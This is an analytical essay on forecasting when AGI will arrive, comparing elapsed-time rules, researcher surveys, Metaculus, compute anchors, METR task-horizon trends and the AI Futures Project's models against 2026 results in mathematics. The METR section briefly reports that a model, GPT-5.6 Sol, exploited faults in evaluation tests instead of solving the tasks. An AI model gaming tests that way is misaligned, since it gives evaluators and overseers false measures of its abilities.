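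A forecaster can reasonably keep saying "about twenty years" for decades. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year should give a median estimate of 23 years away, and should repeat it every year until AGI arrives. Starting in 1956, this person would have named 1979, then 2002, then 2025. Even if the 3% were right, each date had an even chance of passing without AGI, so three misses in a row would happen one time in eight. The misses are therefore a reason to lower the 3%, but not by much. They would be much stronger evidence against someone who had been 90% sure of each date, because three misses at that confidence should happen only one time in a thousand.

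Most early predictors did not say how confident they were. Open Philanthropy found the same problem when it looked at long-range forecasts in general, which were often too vague to score and rarely came with a stated probability. We can tell that Minsky's prediction of "within a generation" was wrong, but not how confident he was in it.

The stronger part of the everyday argument is the claim that today's forecasters make the same kind of judgement as Simon and Minsky did. This is true of forecasters who rely on a feeling about how fast AI is moving. But Simon and Newell admitted in 1957 that successful programs of the kind they had in mind were "still very few", while forecasters can now test systems on thousands of tasks, make short-term predictions and check them.

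### Forecasts that came too late

*Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, compares what AI researchers predicted in 2016 with what had happened by 2023. These are some of the milestones.

| Milestone | Predicted | Achieved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
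| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.5 years too early |

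AI learned to write and program years before researchers expected, while other skills took longer. But comparing the forecasts with results in 2023 exaggerates how often researchers were too pessimistic, because by then a prediction of 2026 could be proved too late but not too early. Predictions of AGI have the reverse bias, since until AGI arrives they can be proved too early but not too late. Even so, missing by four or five years on a ten-year forecast is a large error, and it came in the abilities that matter most for AGI, while physical tasks such as folding laundry matter less.

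The blog Planned Obsolescence also found that most experts had not expected the progress language models made in 2022 and 2023. But Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, just before those surprises. It found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. People who now assume that AI will always progress faster than forecast are relying on a few years of progress, mostly in language.

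Armstrong and Sotala made one such error themselves. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem when nobody could predict when it would be solved, but added that its age "hints that it probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". A mathematician working with an AI system proved it fourteen years later.

Forecasts that put AGI too far away can also lead to bad decisions. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes watching acquaintances build their careers around AI and thinking it "a pretty bad bet", a judgement he now regards as a serious mistake. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of letting bad AI timelines guide its funding, and invites readers to show otherwise. This is hard to settle while people still disagree about when AGI will arrive. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky gave transformative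 AI about a 50% chance by 2060 and more than a 10% chance by 2036. If it arrives in 2028, his median will have been 32 years too late, though his forecast did allow for arrival by 2036.

### Early dates that have recently passed

Some newer predictions of early arrival can already be checked. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who extrapolated trends in computing power, predicted in a 1988 book that human-level machines would arrive by 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. That prediction failed. Cautious predictions have done better over at least one recent decade. In March 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of a leading AI society. None of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. However, 92.5% thought it would take more than 25 years or never happen, which nobody can check until 2041.

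Elon Musk's forecast is harder to score because it depends on what "surpass" means. In November 2023 he said that AI would surpass the smartest human within about three years. That deadline passed at the end of November 2026, days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Musk has a case if surpassing the smartest human means solving problems that no human could. But the best models still failed many ordinary computer tasks that autumn, so he was wrong if it means being better at everything people use their intelligence for.

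A prediction in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* that AI will match Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027 has the same problem. A commenter complains that this sounds like a prediction of Nobel-worthy discoveries, which take years, but thinks it only means doing tasks that would take a prizewinner hours, days, or perhaps weeks. Unless the forecaster says in advance which would count, the forecaster can claim success on the easier reading while a critic declares failure on the harder one.

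## Testing the rules on problems that have since been solved

Many long-open problems have since been solved, so we can check how well the rules that turn a problem's age into a date would have predicted their solutions. It is easy to bias such a test by accident. If a tester applies Gott's rule at dates spread evenly over the years a problem was open, half of the medians are guaranteed to be too early and half too late, as with the yearly forecasts of AGI. If a tester applies the rule only in the year before the solution, it will always seem badly wrong, because it gives a problem that has been open for fifty years only about a 2% chance of being solved in the next year.

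A fair test therefore needs a list of problems and a forecast date chosen without regard to the outcomes, and the list must include problems that are still unsolved. Gott's test on Broadway plays met these conditions because he used every play running on a single day. But few plays run for decades, so his success with them is weak evidence that his method works for research efforts as old as AI.

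### Chess, Go and two conjectures

In 1950 Claude Shannon published a paper on how to program a computer to play chess. A forecaster applying Gott's rule in 1990, and counting from Shannon's paper, would have estimated a median date of 2030 for a machine that could beat the world champion. The rule would have given a 15% chance of success by 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. For Go, a forecaster could count from about 1968, when Albert Zobrist wrote one of the first programs to play a complete game. In 2010 the rule would have given a median date of 2052 and about a 12% chance of success by 2016, when a Google DeepMind program defeated Lee Sedol, whom Live Science calls the period's best player.

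Only someone who already knew the answers would pick 1990 and 2010, the dates that make these look like two bad misses. Dates can be chosen with hindsight for mathematical problems too. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Fortune (2026) reports that it had been unsolved since 1939 when an AI model resolved it in July 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is younger, dating to 1999 according to Xu (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Xu explains it with a panel of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one switch is in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. Under the hypothesis, no method of finding a setting that satisfies all the rules could avoid this exponential growth. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October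 2026.

| Problem | Counted from | Solved | Median date, from an early forecast | Median date, from a late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1950 | 1997 | 1970 (made in 1960) | 2030 (made in 1990) |
| Beating a top Go player | 1968 | 2016 | 1992 (made in 1980) | 2052 (made in 2010) |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 2026 | 1981 (made in 1960) | 2101 (made in 2020) |
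| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | 2026 | 2011 (made in 2005) | 2041 (made in 2020) |

Every early forecast was too optimistic, by 15 to 45 years, and every late one was too pessimistic, by 15 to 75 years. Averaging the two columns would make the rule look more accurate because the opposite errors would offset each other. The rule would look consistently biased if only one column were shown.

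Even with honest dates, a handful of cases would provide little evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten problems a 12% chance of being solved within a decade, and two of them are. That result is only about 1.2 times as likely if the true chance was 24% as if it was 12%. Distinguishing between the two takes dozens of problems, and mathematics is one of the few fields that has that many.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

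AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Some of the conjectures were still open, so their full waiting times were unknown. To account for this, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). It counts an open conjecture as unresolved for as long as it has been observed, much as a drug trial counts patients who are still alive when the trial ends as having survived until then.

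The share of conjectures still open over time closely fits exponential decay with a half-life of 117 years. This implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, no matter how long it has been open. Under Gott's rule, that chance would decrease as the conjecture ages.

| Years a conjecture has been open | Chance of resolution in the next ten years, by Gott's rule | The same, with a half-life of 117 years |
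|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 17% | 5.8% |
| 167 | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 5.8% |

The two methods agree only for conjectures about as old as the Riemann hypothesis. For a ten-year-old conjecture, the estimate from Gott's rule is almost nine times as optimistic as the estimate from the data.

Some of this gap probably comes from how conjectures get onto Wikipedia. A conjecture proved within two years usually becomes known as a theorem, and few people remember that it was ever open. Leaving these out makes young conjectures look harder than they were. Bergal notes that hard conjectures may also be more notable, and that old ones may be more likely to be remembered if somebody solved them, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were. If the chance of solving a conjecture really falls with age, both biases would make the fall look smaller. There are also few data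 points beyond the first few centuries, and the fit leaves out the final one, at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function could not handle a value of zero.

So the data do not refute the idea that the chance of success falls with age, but they show that a forecaster who used Gott's rule on famous young conjectures would have been far too hopeful. AGI has been famous since the start, so famous conjectures are the more relevant comparison, if theorems are comparable to AGI at all.

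### Seven problems chosen in 2000

The seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000 are a better test set, though a small one. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The institute chose the problems without knowing which would be solved, and 2000 is a natural date for the forecasts.

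| Problem | Open since | Chance of resolution by 2026, by Gott's rule in 2000 | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 16% | Solved in 2026 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 21% | Solved in 2003 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934 | 28% | Solved in 2026 |
| Hodge conjecture | 1950 | 34% | Open |
| Yang–Mills mass gap | 1954 | 36% | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1965 | 43% | Open |
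| P versus NP | 1971 | 47% | Open |

Which rule predicts better depends on the year in which the count stops. At the end of 2025, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved. The chances under Gott's rule added up to 2.2 solutions by then, while a constant annual chance of 1 in 170 gave almost exactly one. Two more problems were then solved within three months, bringing the total to three, closer to the 2.3 predicted by Gott's rule than to the one predicted by the constant chance.

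Gott's rule also got the order wrong. It gives the youngest problems the best chance of being solved, but the three that were solved were the three oldest. If age made no difference, the chance of that would be one in 35. The start dates are debatable, but the most likely change, dating the Navier–Stokes problem from the nineteenth century when the equations were written, would make it even older. A plausible explanation is that the oldest problems on a list like this have drawn the most effort and have the most mathematics built around them. If so, age reflects accumulated work as well as difficulty, which is a reason not to treat seventy years of AI research as pure failure.

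### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians checked the proof's 17 million lines the next day with several verification programs. Under the age rule, the hypothesis had about a 0.6% chance of being solved within a year, and the median date for a solution was 2193.

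The 0.6% proves little on its own, because a problem has to be solved at some age, and the rule gives any 167-year-old problem a low chance each year. Adding more successes does not help if we pick them afterwards. By the same rule, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had about a 3.6% chance of being resolved within a year. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2009 and concerns how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs, had about a 5.6% chance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed it with Andris Ambainis, announced in November that an AI system had proved it. Multiplying the three figures gives odds of about 85,000 to 1 against, but the calculation is worthless. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems from a pool of 1,273. If each has a 1 in 170 chance a year, seven or eight of them should be solved every year, and anyone could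 then pick three and calculate similarly long odds.

The Clay list does not have this weakness because it is 26 years old. Six of its problems were open at the start of 2026. If each had an independent 1 in 170 chance of being solved that year, two or more would be solved in about one year in 2,000. Under Gott's rule, which gives the younger problems better odds, this would happen in about one year in 400. Something had clearly changed, and neither rule could take it into account.

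People who were watching AI did somewhat better than the rules. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026. Gott's rule gives about a 1.7% chance that at least one of the remaining five would be solved in the last three months of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, which was off by 24 years, compared with 167 years for the age rule's median.

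### Counting the failures too

In spring 2026 Tao still described AI's record in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He meant that nobody could work out a success rate from announcements alone. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

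Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, and a website devoted to him lists 652 open problems. Bloom chose 68 of them for a test, favouring the interesting and difficult ones. Five AI models tried all 68 without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in one run. If 1 in 170 conjectures is solved each year, about one of these 68 should be solved every two and a half years, so two would normally take about five years.

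Other attempts where we know how many problems were tried support the same conclusion. Clark (2026), in *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job*, relays results from a Google system that solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, including two that had been open for 56 years, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that by OpenAI's count 63% of the 372 are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases.

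| Problems attempted | Number | Fully solved | Years it should take to solve that many, at 1 in 170 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems tried by Google's system | 353 | 9 | 4 |
| Number-sequence conjectures tried by Google's system | 492 | 44 | 15 |
| Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | 5 |
| Problems put to OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 | About 234 | 10 |
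| Clay problems open at the start of 2026 | 6 | 2 | 57 |

The figures in the last column are probably exaggerated. The 1 in 170 comes from famous conjectures, while many of the problems in the table are obscure. Some may have stayed open because nobody had spent a serious week on them, and a human expert with a free month would have solved a few. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* adds that most of AI's early help with Erdős problems was a kind of literature search, which sometimes turned up a solution that already existed. Counting those problems as newly solved inflates the rate. OpenAI also chose its own 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues note that it had to withdraw three proofs and repair fourteen.

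Only a very large correction would bring the rate back to normal, though. About 42% of OpenAI's results, covering some 156 problems, have a complete machine-checked proof. Some of those proofs may cover only special cases, but we would expect just 23 or 24 of 4,000 ordinary conjectures to be resolved in a whole year. Leech and colleagues also report that the release appears to include proofs for 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems, compared with three in an ordinary year. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI models ranked the problems and ProofAtlas dates its current edition to the day of the release. AI Impacts' own list would be a better choice because it is public, people chose the entries, and it was last updated in 2020, too early for anyone to have tailored it to the results of 2026.

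### How a new tool changes the annual chance

A constant annual chance is an average over all the methods mathematicians have had. When a much better method appears, many problems can be solved at about the same time because they all needed that method. Both rules treat the problems as independent, so they make such a cluster of solutions look extremely unlikely.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest example. It had stood for 27 years when OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. A day later Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. Two companies refuting the hypothesis in the same week would be unlikely if it had a fixed small chance of being refuted each year, but unsurprising if both had recently built models capable of refuting it.

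The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear example. Williams mentions a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If the proof is correct, the most famous result of the year was close to being proved without AI, and part of the burst in 2026 was luck.

Counting calendar years also doesn't show how many attempts a new tool allows. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that its results took an average of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost between $100 and $1,000. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems that no mathematician would have had time for. A rule that treats each year as one trial counts a single attempt on each of those problems in 2026,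 just as it does for 1926.

Recent failures with the new tool also mean little. In August 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had tried other major problems "without success . . . (yet)". The Algorithmic Bridge, which quotes him, understood these to include some of the Clay problems. The following month, OpenAI solved a Clay problem. Anyone who had counted the August failures as trials and lowered the estimate would have moved it in the wrong direction.

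It would be equally wrong to assume that the new rate will last. If a tool can solve only a tenth of all open problems and does so within a year, while the rest keep their 1 in 170 chance, the average annual chance of a problem being solved jumps to about 10.5%, then drops back to 0.6% until a better tool arrives. Tao (2026) has warned of something similar, that people are using up good open problems without replacing them. Mathematicians can always invent more questions, but most would teach them nothing. However, the tools have been improving every few months, so the rate has had little time to drop back.

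The 2026 results don't show whether the new tools will help with the search for AGI, given the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Williams points out that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the results do refute one common use of the age argument. Someone who said in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably survive the decade *because* it had survived 166 years was assuming that the tools would stay the same, and someone who makes this argument about AGI is assuming the same thing.

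The wording of a goal matters in these tests too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is false as stated, but every practical problem of this type is as hard as before, so a forecaster who had predicted "no useful shortcut by 2030" could still be right.

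### Goals that nobody has reached

Chess and Go are both successes, and a test made only of successes favours optimists. Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant since about 1951, but no fusion plant yet supplies the public with electricity. Medical researchers have wanted an HIV vaccine since 1984, when the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, but none has been licensed.

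Applied in 2016, Gott's rule gave fusion power a 13% chance of arriving by 2026 and an HIV vaccine a 24% chance. Neither arrived, so the rule was much more accurate than Heckler had been. But it deserves only modest credit, because it would have done badly at earlier dates. Its median arrival date for fusion was 1969 when applied in 1960, and its median for the vaccine was 1996 when applied in 1990. A pessimist who gave every hard goal a 1% chance per decade would also have made more accurate forecasts for both in 2016.

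These failures matter more for Davidson's rule, which takes its starting odds from the record of other technologies. Chess took 47 years from Shannon's paper, and Go took 48 from Zobrist's program. With Davidson's preferred first-year odds for AGI, 1 in 300, and one virtual success, the rule gives each game about a 14% chance of being solved that soon, and a 2% chance that both would be. With first-year odds of 1 in 50, the chance of both is 24%. Taken alone, the two games favour the higher odds by about thirteen to one.

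Fusion and the HIV vaccine favor the lower odds. The chance that both would still be unachieved in 2026 was 70% with starting odds of 1 in 300, and 21% with 1 in 50. Adding them to the two games cuts the advantage of the higher odds from thirteen to one to about four to one, and three more unmet goals of similar age would reverse it. The result therefore depends on which problems are included. Because the mix of triumphs and abandoned projects that people remember varies, almost any starting odds could come out ahead.

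Games are also a much easier target than AGI, so Davidson could reasonably accept higher odds for chess and keep 1 in 300 for AGI. That flexibility makes his method sensible but hard to test. Everyone who agrees on a start date gets the same answer from Gott's rule, while Davidson's method requires someone to judge how ambitious each goal looked before anyone had tried it. Anyone making that judgment in 2026 already knows the outcomes, and Davidson admitted the same hindsight problem for AGI.

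A convincing test would start from goals that engineers wrote down decades ago, including those since forgotten. Judges who did not know the outcomes would set the odds, perhaps using only descriptions with names and dates removed. Even then, most of the goals would have to be old for their outcomes to be known, so the test would measure how well the method worked when people did all the research.

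## How other forecasting methods compare

An elapsed-time estimate leaves out what AI systems can do. Forecasters who want to use that evidence can survey AI researchers, pool predictions on a website, estimate how much compute AGI would need, or extend the trend in a measurable ability. These methods give much earlier dates than counting years does, but forecasters have had to revise those dates often, mostly in the same direction.

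### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at the leading machine learning conferences about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is slightly more demanding than AGI as defined here. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* lists the 2016 median under 2018, the year a journal published the results.

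The forecast date barely moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and may have given respondents new information, but people in the field could already see that language models had been improving quickly since 2019. Many respondents had probably not thought much about the date until AI was in the news.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its respondents answered before the first reasoning models appeared and three years before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

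The answers also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave others a set of years and asked for the chance by each. Both versions measure the same probability curve, so they should give the same median, but people who named years gave earlier dates. This is the framing effect of ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues warn about.

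Asking researchers about jobs produces a larger discrepancy. The median forecast for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view for a survey to measure.

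### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, participants give probabilities for questions with written criteria, and the site combines their forecasts and scores them once the answer is known. According to the newsletter *AGI Timelines*, the median forecast for AGI moved from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026, when forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months later.

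These dates depend on Metaculus's criteria. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the criteria include robotics, which AGI as defined here does not require. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general AI", for which the February median was about 2027. The November 2027 date that Longterm Wiki gives as Metaculus's forecast for AGI probably comes from this easier question.

One forecast on the easier question has already proved too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast that weak human-like AI would arrive in January 2026, but the question was still open that February. A single miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, because a median forecast has an even chance of being too early.

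The steady movement of the main AGI forecast is more worrying. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether they will next move the date earlier or later. This forecast moved 29 years in six years, mostly in one direction, which suggests that the forecasters responded too slowly to each sign of progress. AI may instead have surprised them several times in a row through bad luck. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single question.

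Metaculus's scores give forecasters a reason to be careful, but the incentive works best for questions that close soon. A participant who is wrong about AGI may not lose any points for decades.

### How much compute AGI might need

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, starts by guessing how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The guesses range from about 10²⁴ operations, based on the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, based on the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Other guesses in between start from a neural network about as large as a brain and vary how much experience it needs to learn.

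Cotra gave each guess a weight and then estimated three trends: how fast better methods would reduce the compute required, how fast compute would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. She treated the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that someone could afford the required compute by then. Her median was about 2050.

Epoch compared Davidson's framework with other forecasts from the early 2020s and listed its median as after 2100. It listed a median of 2052 for Cotra's model and 2043 for Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Most of the other models and personal judgements also gave dates decades earlier than Davidson's, although they did not all forecast the same event.

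Cotra's largest known error was underestimating how quickly methods improve. She relied on the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 16 months, but she assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. Later estimates for language models are closer to eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. An error of that size can move the forecast date by many years even if every biological guess is right.

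In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She said that most of the change came from further thought and discussion rather than from events. Revising a model this way is reasonable, but it shows how much the result depended on choices she could have made differently in 2020. The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the result depends heavily on their weights, which Cotra had to set by judgement.

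Training runs have since passed the low anchor, which is the number of operations a brain performs by adulthood. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that many. Unless AGI has arrived, matching the brain's total is not enough to produce it.

### Extending the trend in task length

The most closely watched trend in AI abilities comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then has an AI system try the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

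The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A system with this horizon can't necessarily do half of every kind of two-hour work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people timed on them start with little background, like new employees.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled every seven months. Growth then sped up, reaching about tenfold a year in early 2026 according to *METR Time Horizons*. In November METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

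Turning this into a date for AGI requires guessing how long a task AGI must be able to do. The table starts from a task length of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and compares the recent doubling time with the original one.

| Task length that AGI requires | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Four work weeks | April 2027 | November 2027 |
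| One work year | May 2028 | End of 2029 |
| A forty-year career | End of 2029 | Early 2033 |

The longest requirement is 500 times the shortest, but because growth is exponential, it delays the forecast date by less than three years at the recent pace. The forecast depends on the assumptions that this growth will continue and that AGI is a matter of doing longer tasks of this kind.

Errors in the individual measurements matter less than their size suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the recent pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January,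 the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The most capable models are hard to measure because they can do nearly all of METR's test tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% interval for the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." The choice of curve fitted to the test results is another source of error. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve could lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

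Cheating by the model can change a time-horizon estimate even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited faults in the tests instead of solving the tasks. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, a gap equal to about sixteen months of progress at the recent pace. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous time. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

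Equal growth in task length may also not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth required relatively little improvement in AI ability. Outside the range of two to thirty minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this is not a reason to expect the trend to stop now.

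Extrapolation can also be too cautious. One group of researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task AI could do without writing out any reasoning. Their median prediction was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of their forecast.

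The larger objection is that AGI must also do open-ended work that no program can score, and models still lag at that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the central question as how far progress on work that computers can check carries over to work they can't. Forecasters can't answer that question by extending a straight line through METR's software results.

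### From better coding to faster research

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, tries to forecast AI systems speeding up AI research, a step that the task-length trend leaves out. Two of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027.

AI Futures Project's first model of 2026 used the length of tasks AI can complete to forecast when companies would have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts moved partly because METR had changed its tasks and found that this length was growing faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would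 need from three years to one.

By August the researchers had concluded that relying on task lengths had "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite length would be enough. AI Futures Project (2026) therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding twenty times as fast. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates put the automated coder in about May 2028.

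The weakest input is the current speed-up from AI. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of about 4 times in April 2026, while a METR study found one between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. If we keep Kokotajlo's other numbers, starting from 4 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. That range is narrow compared with those from elapsed-time rules, but the dates are for automated coding, which is only part of AGI.

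A third method used the revenue of AI companies, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as some reason for confidence, since he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. But it is a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods with the same general view of AI progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that unconscious bias was possible.

Events then moved faster than the model had predicted. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%.

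They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher standard than AGI as defined here. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

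These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so the researchers' overall probabilities should be lower. They also rely heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up at a single company, Anthropic, from a study that Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted. If that speed-up were a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, much of the reason for the revision would disappear.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the group's *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. By August, the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate.

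### The methods side by side

None of these methods has a record on AGI itself. The table judges them on calibration, informativeness and stability, using the closest evidence available.

| Method and recent result | Calibration | Informativeness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's and Laplace's rules: 2096 or 2097 | Good when averaged over every age, poor for young, famous conjectures | Very low | Choosing what to count can move the median to the 2030s |
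| Davidson's framework in 2021: 8% by 2036 | No fair test yet | Low | Reasonable inputs gave 1% to 18% |
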